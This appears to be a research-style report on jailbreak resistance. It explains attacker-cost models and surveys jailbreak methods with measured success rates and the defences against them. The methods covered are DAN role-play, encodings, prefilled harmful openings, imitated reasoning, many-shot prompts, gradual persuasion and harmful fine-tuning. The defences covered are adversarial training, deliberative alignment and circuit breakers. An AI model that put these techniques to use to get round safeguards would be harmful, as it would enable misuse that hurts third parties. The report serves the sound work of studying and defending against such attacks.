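# Jailbreak resistance as a control on AI misuse

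## What is a jailbreak, and what is resistance to it meant to prevent?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help its developer meant it to refuse. These models are large language models, the systems behind chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Most people use them for harmless things, but Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, cite lone actors who planned mass shootings and bombings with a model's help, terrorist groups that used models in combat and day-to-day operations, and states that used them in cyberattacks. Developers try to withhold such help, and the people who want it look for jailbreaks. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full immunity to jailbreaks is probably impossible for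 any model, so the question is how much making jailbreaks harder reduces misuse.

### How a model comes to refuse

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages in training a chat model. In pre-training, the developer runs a very large amount of text and other material through a neural network, a set of numerical connections that training adjusts. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information about the world, including chemistry, biology and computer security, but the developer has not yet trained it in how to respond to users. In post-training, the developer does this by showing the model examples of good answers, then rewarding it for outputs that people prefer and penalising it for the rest.

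Refusal training, which is part of this later stage, teaches the model to decline harmful requests. For example, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the company trains Claude to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. The model mostly keeps the underlying knowledge, so a differently worded prompt may still bring it out.

A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to stop people from misusing its model, such as refusal training. Many developers add classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical service that also checks customers' identities, bans accounts, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and refers the worst cases to the police. Defence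 in depth means using several safeguards so that one failure is not enough to cause harm.

Most of these outer layers require the developer to stay involved whenever the model is used, which an API (application programming interface) makes possible. The user's request goes to the developer's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. The developer can therefore update its filters, watch for patterns of abuse, cut off a customer or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run or alter them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the developer then has none of those powers and cannot take the release back. Theft of the weights has much the same effect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats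 the security of the weights as part of misuse prevention because whoever holds them can get around many of the other measures.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks unblock far more than others. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. In June 2026, for example, Amazon researchers got Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic checked and found that weaker models could identify the same ones. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe and contrasts it with a screenshot of a model saying something toxic once.

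The difference between a universal jailbreak and one that works on a single question matters because causing serious harm usually requires answers to many questions. Someone who has to find a new trick for each question will take a long time and may not finish, while someone with a universal jailbreak can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

Researchers differ on how much a technique must unlock to count as universal. Timm and colleagues require an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) above 75% in at least one domain. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, a filtering system, it required a single technique to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Clymer and colleagues are stricter still. They require a procedure, automatic or trivially easy to carry out, that turns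 any question into a prompt whose answer matches what unrestricted access would give. A technique that worked on eight questions in ten would meet the first standard but not the other two, so the strength of a "no universal jailbreak found" result depends on the definition used.

People also disagree about whether the least serious bypasses count as jailbreaks. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, so that they are more likely to catch the dangerous ones. A user can therefore get past a classifier without obtaining anything useful to a criminal. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Fable 5's launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real one. A developer has an obvious interest in a strict definition, but it is still right to judge a bypass by the help the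 user obtains. The usual measure of that help is uplift, which is how much further a person gets towards causing harm with the model than with the other tools available.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but normally the victim in a prompt injection. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model will read while it works, such as a web page or a database, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. Bengio and colleagues note that this is particularly hard to defend against because neither the user nor the developer controls the hostile text.

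People constantly confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, as the programmer Simon Willison, who coined the second term, complained in a blog post (Willison, 2024). He counts an attack as prompt injection only if it targets an application that joins trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from elsewhere, a test that *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes. But two standard catalogues of AI attacks, OWASP's LLM Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection, according to the security firm Pillar Security.

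The distinction matters for misuse because the remedies differ. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes criminals who deploy AI agents (models that act on a computer with little supervision) from criminals who hijack other people's agents. A filter trained to spot weapons questions will do little against a hijacker, whose hidden instruction may be as ordinary as "forward this file" and is a problem because of who gave it. Banning the account would punish the agent's owner rather than the hijacker.

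### From intent to harm

A successful jailbreak is only one of the steps that lead to a disaster. A person has to want to cause harm, choose a model, get past its safeguards, receive help that is both correct and usable, act on it, and not be stopped. Jailbreak resistance directly affects whether the person gets past the safeguards. Its effect on the other steps is less obvious.

Clymer and colleagues model the danger from novices who attempt some large-scale harm. The expected damage per year is

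R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts in a year, D the damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) the chance of success for someone who invests time t. The uplift from a safeguarded model is R with that model on the market minus R without it. Safeguards enter through p(t) alone. If a novice could put Q harmful requests a day to an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards for r requests costs E(r) extra days in total, then

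p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. In a hypothetical example, a project needs 200 answers and an unguarded model would supply ten a day, so the work takes 20 days. If evasion adds 60 days, the attacker reaches the same point on day 80. This delay wouldn't stop someone prepared to spend a year, so whether it prevents anything depends on f(t), that is, on how many people would keep going for 20 days but not for 80.

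The equation also shows why universal jailbreaks worry developers so much. If each request needs its own trick, E(r) rises with every question. A universal jailbreak takes a lot of time to discover but little to use afterwards, and someone who copies one from the internet may not need to discover it at all. Anthropic follows the same logic in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It says it aims to make Fable 5 jailbreaks either narrow or very resource-intensive to produce, and to use monitoring to catch the ones that work.

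This is a toy model, as Clymer and colleagues say, and some of its assumptions are false. It holds the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out people whom safeguards deter from trying. It also leaves out attackers who switch from one assistant to another, which is a serious omission. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold between developers, and they warn that attackers could shop around. Trust-and-safety staff interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) describe something similar already happening. One said that misusers moved to open-source models as commercial chatbots gained safeguards. Resistance in one product pushes some misuse elsewhere, and the amount it prevents altogether depends on how good the alternatives are.

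Resistance has a modest side effect on the quality of the help an attacker gets. During a public contest in 2025, Anthropic let jailbreakers use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough to count. A real attacker has no such grader and, as the company pointed out, can test an answer only by trying to follow it, which is slow and difficult. For a novice working with a dangerous substance, it is presumably risky too.

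Jailbreak resistance has almost no effect on whether someone can act on the advice. A would-be poisoner still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, though Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much those barriers still hold people back. Other controls apply at this stage, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or securing power grids and hospitals against intrusion. In the formula, they lower p(t) or D and do not change E(r). Jailbreak resistance gives some help in stopping the person. Police can arrest him without it, but if he must try fifty prompts to get one answer, the developer's monitoring has fifty chances to detect him, and a banned account delays him further.

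### Who the attackers are

Because the success of a jailbreak depends so much on the attacker's time and skill, it makes sense to assess resistance against a particular type of attacker. Most attackers fall into three rough types: casual users, determined novices, and skilled or state-backed groups.

Casual users will spend only minutes trying to jailbreak a model, perhaps by pasting in a prompt that someone else posted. They may be curious or running a small fraud. A modest obstacle is enough to stop them, but developers have not put one in front of every harmful topic. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, but about ten minutes on other harmful topics.

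Most safeguards are designed with a determined novice in mind. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count only efforts of more than two weeks as attempts. Company policies are vaguer. Zhang compared how twelve developers' safety policies describe attackers. For chemical and biological weapons, Amazon's policy describes "a non-subject matter expert", OpenAI's describes anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's describes people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. For cyberattacks, the start-up Magic described a much better-resourced novice, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. Zhang fairly objects that a test meant to be realistic has to specify which attacker it represents.

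Zhang reproduces a scale from the research organisation RAND on which skilled groups range from crime syndicates to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. These groups can work on a jailbreak for months, but they need AI's help less. Experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) put a syndicate-level group's baseline chance of getting into the target's systems, an early step in an attack, at 60%, and thought this left limited room for AI to improve it. Even so, *Regulating AI Agents* cites a group, most likely Chinese and state-sponsored, that reportedly used agents built on Claude for cyber-espionage. Zhang also notes that in early 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

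Expertise in a field is also separate from expertise in jailbreaking, and Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this. A trained virologist, for example, may be very bad at manipulating a chatbot. A well-funded group can recruit people with each skill, but a novice working alone has neither and has to find a jailbreak or someone willing to share one.

Nearly all published company policies set triggers for offensive cyber capabilities and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with the most detail on chemical and biological weapons. Timm and colleagues name bioweapons and cyberattacks as the two areas where developers have worked hardest on safeguards. The plainest reason for this focus is the potential damage. In 2025, several developers added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such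 weapons. Biological and chemical projects also tend to need long series of questions, which gives a filter many chances to catch them. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument for safeguards is hard to make where a few requests are enough.

Cyber misuse is a priority for a more immediate reason, since criminals and state-linked groups already use models in their operations. It is also harder to filter, because most of the work is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A defender looking for a flaw to fix and an attacker looking for the same flaw to exploit may type the same request. Often they differ only in identity and authorisation, which are not visible in the prompt. A developer that blocks such requests to stop criminals will also turn away honest security staff, producing false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked.

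## How have jailbreak techniques changed since 2022, and why do they work?

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people were sharing free prompts online that anyone could paste in to get it to answer questions it normally refused. By 2026, the best-defended systems resist most prompts of this kind, and finding a universal jailbreak for one of them usually takes specialist work. Role-play prompts from 2023 still work on many weaker models. The techniques have changed much more than the weaknesses they exploit, some of which researchers now understand fairly well.

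### Two gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argued that safety training fails in two ways, which it called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Much of the later research starts from this explanation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives don't conflict in most conversations, but an attacker can write a prompt so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or writing something very improbable given the text so far. The training that favours obedience and fluency may then outweigh the training that favours refusal. In a role-play jailbreak, for example, the attacker gives the model detailed instructions for playing a character who never refuses.

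Mismatched generalisation occurs because pre-training is broader than safety training. In pre-training, a model learns skills, such as reading encoded messages, that safety training may never have covered. If a harmful request relies on one of these skills, the model can understand and answer it, but its training to refuse may not carry over.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which were then leading models. They used 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own red-teaming (authorized attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), so the companies had already had a chance to train against them. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests and Claude to none. The most effective method overall, which combined several simple ideas, got harmful answers to 94% of the requests from GPT-4 and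 81% from Claude. For every request, at least one method worked on each model.

Those totals show that the models were vulnerable, but comparisons between variants of a method are better evidence of why the attacks worked. One method relied on an opening phrase that made a refusal improbable. Replacing that phrase with a neutral greeting cut the method's success rate on GPT-4 from 22% to 6%. Another relied on instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, and reversing them cut its success rate from 25% to zero. Encoded requests got harmful answers from GPT-4 34% of the time but almost never from the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, because it usually couldn't decode them.

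Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve either problem, and that each new skill might make a new attack possible. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't read a code, for example, can't flag a request written in it. Their prediction about size has held up reasonably well. Davies reported in December 2025 that more capable models had been only slightly more robust in a public attack contest, and that the large improvements came from companies' deliberate investment in safeguards.

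The explanation still rests on indirect evidence. Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate, so their figures measure failures to refuse and provide little evidence about uplift. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two failure modes a "prominent hypothesis" and said the specific reasons for failure were insufficiently understood.

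### Refusal in the first few words

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and chooses each token in light of everything before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mainly changes the first few of these choices. Suppose x is a request and h a harmful answer whose first token is h₁. The probability that the model writes h is

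P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Safety training can bring the probability of a harmful response close to zero by making its first token very unlikely, while leaving the rest of the response as likely as before once that token appears. The model then looks safe in ordinary tests. But if anything gets it past the first token, safety training has barely changed how it continues.

The researchers looked for this pattern in two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. They gave the same harmful answers to each safety-trained model and its base version, which had no safety training, and measured how far the two versions' predictions diverged at each token. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. They then made the base models begin their answers with a stock refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful answers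 fell from 69% to 2% for Llama-2 and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. Much of what looks like a trained sense of harm can therefore come from a habit of opening with a refusal.

When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the safety-trained Llama-2 produced harmful content 42% of the time. With 40 tokens in place, the rate rose to 57%.

Qi and colleagues traced this to how developers train models. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. Rewarding and penalising the model's own answers doesn't teach it to do this either, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful beginnings it would need to learn to recover from.

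To test whether this was a cause, they gave Llama-2 further training that included 256 artificial examples of answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Afterwards, when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the model continued harmfully 3% of the time, down from 42%. It also became more resistant to two other kinds of attack and stayed almost as useful on ordinary tasks, but one automated attack still succeeded on 18% of requests, down from 37%.

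Research from 2026 suggests that the weakness persists, at least in small models. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. Interfering with the first half of the response was enough to break refusal, while interfering with the second half did almost nothing. Developers can train models to keep refusing later into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that, between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, suppressed unsafe text nearly three times as strongly as a standard method.

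The largest commercial models are harder to study because outsiders can't inspect them, but they have also been vulnerable. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 that prompting the model as if it had already begun a harmful answer was "sometimes effective" (quoted by Willison). This technique was available to developers using the API but not to ordinary chat users.

### Who the model takes to be speaking

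A chat model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, web pages and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text. Markers in the stream label each part with a role, and training teaches the model to give the roles different authority. The model should follow the developer's instructions over the user's and treat web pages only as information. It relies heavily on its own reasoning, because reasoning is useful only if the model acts on it.

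Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that these labels do much less than developers intend. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the labels for each of five roles, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to tell the roles apart. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. But when the researchers applied it to a real conversation, it responded to style. Passages in the style of the model's reasoning registered as reasoning with a probability of 85% with the right labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with labels that assigned them to the user. In all four open-weight models they probed, text in the style of a user still registered mostly as the user's when they labelled it as tool output.

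A user can create a safety problem by imitating a role with more authority than their own. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding imitations of a model's reasoning to 313 harmful requests and sending them to six OpenAI models. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded against these models at most 4% of the time. Adding the imitated reasoning raised the success rate above 80% for three of the models and to between 17% and 52% for the three versions of GPT-5.

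The imitated reasoning hardly had to make sense. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time, and plausible ones 63%. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%. They also grouped 626 attempts by how strongly the added text registered as the model's own reasoning, and the success rate was 9% in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. Because the style test held the argument constant, it is good evidence that role confusion caused the failures.

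Ye and colleagues suspect that many other jailbreaks also depend on role confusion, but they tested only imitated reasoning and agent hijacking, and they list the question as open. Their probes covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. They also argue that current models resist attacks mainly by memorising known patterns, which would explain why a model can score almost perfectly on a benchmark and still fail against someone who keeps trying new wording.

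### What role-play does inside a model

Role-play was the first kind of jailbreak to become popular, and researchers have recently been able to watch its effect on a model's internal states. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They called the average difference between the model's internal states for the two sets r when they asked plainly, and δ when they put the requests inside a role-play. The strength of the original contrast that survives the role-play is then roughly

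ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A value near one means the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as strongly as before and in the same way, while a value near zero means this distinction has almost disappeared.

Where role-play had overturned a refusal, ρ was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the words of the request in three models, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the markers just before the answer. Where the model still refused, ρ at those markers was 0.26 to 0.30. The model apparently still detects that the request is harmful, but the signal is weak where the answer starts. This fits the finding that refusal depends on the first few words of the answer.

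Chowdhury and colleagues also shifted the internal states at the start of the answer back towards their usual values, which restored refusal, in some settings for every request. This isn't ready to use as a defence, because they built and tested the corrections on the same requests, and a related correction raised Gemma-2's refusal rate on harmless requests by 87 percentage points.

Other jailbreaks seem to work differently. *HARC* (2026) compares how three known attacks affect a model's internal signals of harmfulness and refusal. The role-play prompt weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, the second attack lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal rose, and the third suppressed both. In the first two cases, a strong refusal signal appeared while the model was answering, but too late to change the answer. Fixing one of these failures may not fix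 the others.

### 2023: prompts shared online

Amateurs wrote most of the early role-play prompts. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that appeared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or in public datasets from December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The most widespread group consisted of variants of DAN ("do anything now"), a character supposedly free of OpenAI's rules. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept revising and posting them for more than 100 days.

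The researchers tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups on six models, trying each prompt five times with each of 390 forbidden questions. On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the average attack success rate was 69%, and the best prompt worked almost every time. The average overstates what the prompts added, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, including many on legal advice, financial advice and political lobbying. The effect is clearer for questions about illegal activity, of which the model answered 5% without a jailbreak, 52% with an average one and all of them with the best.

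Jailbreak prompts written for ChatGPT often worked on other models too, including Google's PaLM 2 and several open-weight models. Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for over 240 days. A casual user in 2023 could therefore use universal jailbreaks that required no skill and lasted for months.

Developers responded by training models against the prompts they could see. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play by the time Wei and colleagues tested it, and every role-play prompt failed. It even refused a harmless question framed as role-play, but it was still vulnerable to other methods. OpenAI responded later. The average success rate of the main groups of prompts on GPT-3.5 barely changed between the March and June 2023 versions, then fell from 67% to 10% in the November version.

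OpenAI's November update probably made the model react to the familiar wording of old jailbreak prompts, since it refused them even when Shen and colleagues combined them with a simple sum. Light rewording raised the success rate of the most effective prompt from 48% to as much as 86%. The update was still worth having because most casual users would give up when a pasted prompt stopped working, but it did much less against anyone willing to edit the prompt.

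Filters that look for known jailbreaks also become less effective over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector they trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Jailbreaks changed slowly enough for weekly retraining to keep up. But the prompts came from public collections, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. Shen and colleagues found that some Discord groups were already asking members in 2023 not to post prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

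### Machine search, encodings and long prompts

In mid-2023 Zou and colleagues showed that an automatic search could find odd strings of text that made models comply with harmful requests, and that the same strings sometimes worked on other models. Shallow refusal helps explain why such searches succeed. Qi and colleagues point out that the search only has to make a compliant opening probable, because the model then continues with the harmful answer. Making the whole answer probable would be difficult. When they trained Llama-2 to recover from harmful openings, the success rate of this kind of attack fell from 66% to 19% on one set of requests.

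Automated search for jailbreak prompts made jailbreaking more technical, and few ordinary users adopted it. Piet and colleagues left it out of their main study because it was rarer than handwritten prompts, was costly and required expertise. In June 2026, Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever fully dealt with this class of attack, and thought the company's classifiers were relevant to it.

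Unusual languages and encodings spread in the same year and are the clearest cases of mismatched generalisation. Developers said that safety training in one language carried over to others, but Wei and colleagues took their results with encoded text as a reason to be cautious about how far this extends. Developers can add each known disguise to the training data, but the number of possible disguises grows with the model's skills, and people can combine them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this point with the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination lies outside its safety training.

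Attackers could write much longer prompts once developers increased the amount of text a model could read at once. Anil and colleagues showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that an attacker could fill a long prompt with an invented history in which the assistant had already complied with harmful requests. Ye and colleagues count this as another imitation of a trusted role, since the model's own earlier answers shape how it continues. They also found that a developer's standing instructions register less strongly as developer instructions the further they extend into the prompt, which may be why long sets of instructions lose their priority. Length alone doesn't seem to make a jailbreak work, since Shen and colleagues found no significant relationship between length and success among the prompts shared in 2023.

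### Conversations, images and fine-tuning

Gradual persuasion spreads a jailbreak over several messages. The user starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps, so no single message looks alarming. Researchers measured this technique later and less thoroughly than single-prompt jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues left it as an open question in 2023, and Piet and colleagues excluded it, partly because sending several messages requires more from an attacker. Kwon's results suggest one reason it might work. He found that a harmful opening influences the rest of an answer mainly through the model's general tendency to continue preceding text. A long, cooperative conversation could plausibly have a similar effect.

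A filter that checks only the latest message is poorly suited to stopping a jailbreak spread over several messages. One response is to check the model's answer as well. According to a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers assess the whole answer so far at every token and can stop it partway, however innocently the conversation began.

Images and audio gave attackers new ways to make a request. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks on models that accept more than text, applies the same two failure modes to these attacks. If a developer's safety examples are mostly typed text, a model that can read words in a picture or follow a recording may not have learned to refuse requests made in those forms. This is again mismatched generalisation, and the remedy is again to extend the safeguards to every form of input the model accepts.

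Fine-tuning services gave attackers another way to weaken a model's safeguards. Some developers let customers train a model further on their own examples, and a customer can supply harmful ones. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88% after six training steps. The fine-tuning mostly changed the first few tokens of the model's answers, where its refusals had begun. Customers can also weaken a model by accident. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversation summaries raised the harmful share from 1.5% to 23%.

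One proposed defense is for companies that offer fine-tuning to limit how much it can change a model's predictions for the first five tokens of a response. With this limit, a model trained on harmful examples gave harmful answers about 5% of the time, and models still learned ordinary tasks nearly as well as they did without it. The defense works only when the company runs the training, because someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave the limit out.

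### Specialists and automated attacks in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, a public prompt was no longer enough to jailbreak the best-defended models, at least on the topics their developers cared about most. Davies reports that his team broke one model in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the second model took 40 times as much expert effort to break, but adds that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Davies expects attacks to keep getting more complex, because his team devised more sophisticated ones each time the defenders improved.

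Attackers have also used AI to do more of the work. In 2023, Wei and colleagues asked models to suggest ways of disguising a request, and the models came up with encodings that worked. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could eventually reduce the expert time that a jailbreak takes. For now, specialists are the most likely to build such tools, and UK AISI works with developers to fix the weaknesses it finds.

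Weaker systems have not kept pace. In August 2026, Chowdhury and colleagues tested four role-play settings on four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Developers had known about this style of attack for more than three years. When asked plainly, the models refused between 41% and 99% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. Under role-play, they refused between 0% and 10%. The comparison is imperfect because in three of the models the researchers also removed a short standing instruction when they added the role-play, but Gemma-2, where they made no such change, showed the same pattern.

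Public weights alone don't explain weak resistance, since two of the six models that resisted standard jailbreaks in Ye and colleagues' tests were OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. But both complied more than 80% of the time when attacked with the imitated reasoning, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals out.

Simple rewording can still produce a narrow jailbreak of a very well-defended model. In the Fable 5 case of June 2026, the model refused to review flawed code for security problems but complied when researchers asked it to repair the code, according to Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Willison quotes. The researchers then had to do several steps by hand. Moussouris considered the request a legitimate part of defensive work and denied that it bypassed a safeguard. The researchers didn't need a machine search or a long conversation because the harmful and harmless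 requests were nearly the same.

If jailbreaking has become harder for ordinary users, criminals' discussions of AI should show some sign of it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied 97,895 discussion threads about AI on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to December 2025, then extended the sample to July 2026. Interest in jailbreaks rose a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and until late 2024 sellers regularly advertised supposedly unrestricted models made for crime. Many users asked for free access to these models, but very few described using them successfully. WormGPT, the best known, never featured in as many as 25 threads at a time. Most criminals who used AI used ordinary commercial products.

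Hughes and colleagues take this as encouraging evidence that safeguards, along with the economics of a crowded criminal market, have some effect. Low interest on the forums might also mean that most of these criminals had little use for what a jailbreak would give them. Beginners often preferred ready-made scripts to anything a chatbot wrote. The study also leaves out organised crime groups and states, which have the most money to spend on a private jailbreak and the least reason to discuss it on a forum.

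## How do the defences work, and what do they cost honest users?

A developer can train the model to refuse more reliably, or add filters that check requests and answers. Training usually adds little to the cost of running the model, but the refusals still depend on the same network that the attacker is trying to manipulate. A filter gives the attacker a separate obstacle, but it also uses computing power and blocks some people who meant no harm.

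### Training the model to refuse

The most direct response to a known jailbreak is adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model and then trains it to refuse the attacks that worked. In an early example, developers trained a version of the open-weight model Mistral-7B against automated searches for odd strings of text that jailbreak it. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a search of this kind succeeded against the trained version 8% of the time, compared with 89% for the ordinary Mistral model. The training helped much less against two attacks in which another AI model writes the prompt. One succeeded 60% of the time, down from 70%, and the other 69%, down from 86%. The trained version also scored 6.0 out of 10 on a test of conversational quality, against 7.6 for the ordinary version, though other differences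 in training may explain part of that gap.

OpenAI now does this on a much larger scale, with AI models that write the attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Comparisons like this favour the newer model because attacker models wrote the fixed set of test prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, and Astra also improved against unfamiliar attackers that adapted over several messages. These results are better evidence of general resistance than the results for the Mistral model.

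Even so, a high refusal rate doesn't stop a persistent attacker, and few attackers stop after one try. If someone had 20 prompts as strong as those in the cyber tests, and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be an 83% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next.

Another weakness of older refusal training was that models had to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI first trains the model to be helpful, without any safety examples. It then gives the model many requests together with the relevant policy text, and collects answers whose reasoning refers to that policy. Next it removes the policy from the prompts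 and trains the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. A final stage rewards good answers, as judged by another model that can see the policy.

OpenAI trained its o1 models this way, and they combined resisting jailbreaks with answering harmless requests better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. That is notable because most ways of making a model refuse more attacks also make it refuse more innocent questions. In one example, a user encoded a request for help in hiding from the police and told the model not to print the decoded message. The encoding didn't help the user, because the model decoded the request in its reasoning, compared it with the policy and refused.

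Reasoning also gives attackers something new to imitate, as the experiments with fake reasoning on GPT-5 showed. The method does not replace what a model learned in pre-training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model.

### Disrupting harmful internal states

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues proposed, change what happens inside the model once it starts to produce harmful text, rather than teaching it to recognise attacks. The change applies whatever prompt led to the harmful text.

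The training uses a set of harmful answers and a set of ordinary conversations. Let h₀ be the original model's internal state as it processes a passage, and h the state of the model in training. Training minimises

L = c₁ × max(0, cos(h, h₀)) + c₂ × ‖h − h₀‖

where the first term applies to harmful text and the second to ordinary text. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The first term therefore pushes the model's states on harmful text away from the ones that would have let it continue, and the second keeps everything else as it was. The weights c₁ and c₂ shift during training, from an emphasis on disruption towards an equal balance. A model that starts on a harmful answer then tends to break off or produce nonsense.

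Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers against nine kinds of attack and plain harmful requests. The average success rate fell from 77% to 10% for Mistral-7B, and from 38% to 4% for Meta's Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss of ability on standard tests. One of the largest gains was against attacks that exploit the shallowness of refusal by supplying the beginning of a harmful answer. The ordinary Llama-3 continued the answer 85% of the time, and the version with circuit breakers did so 3% of the time.

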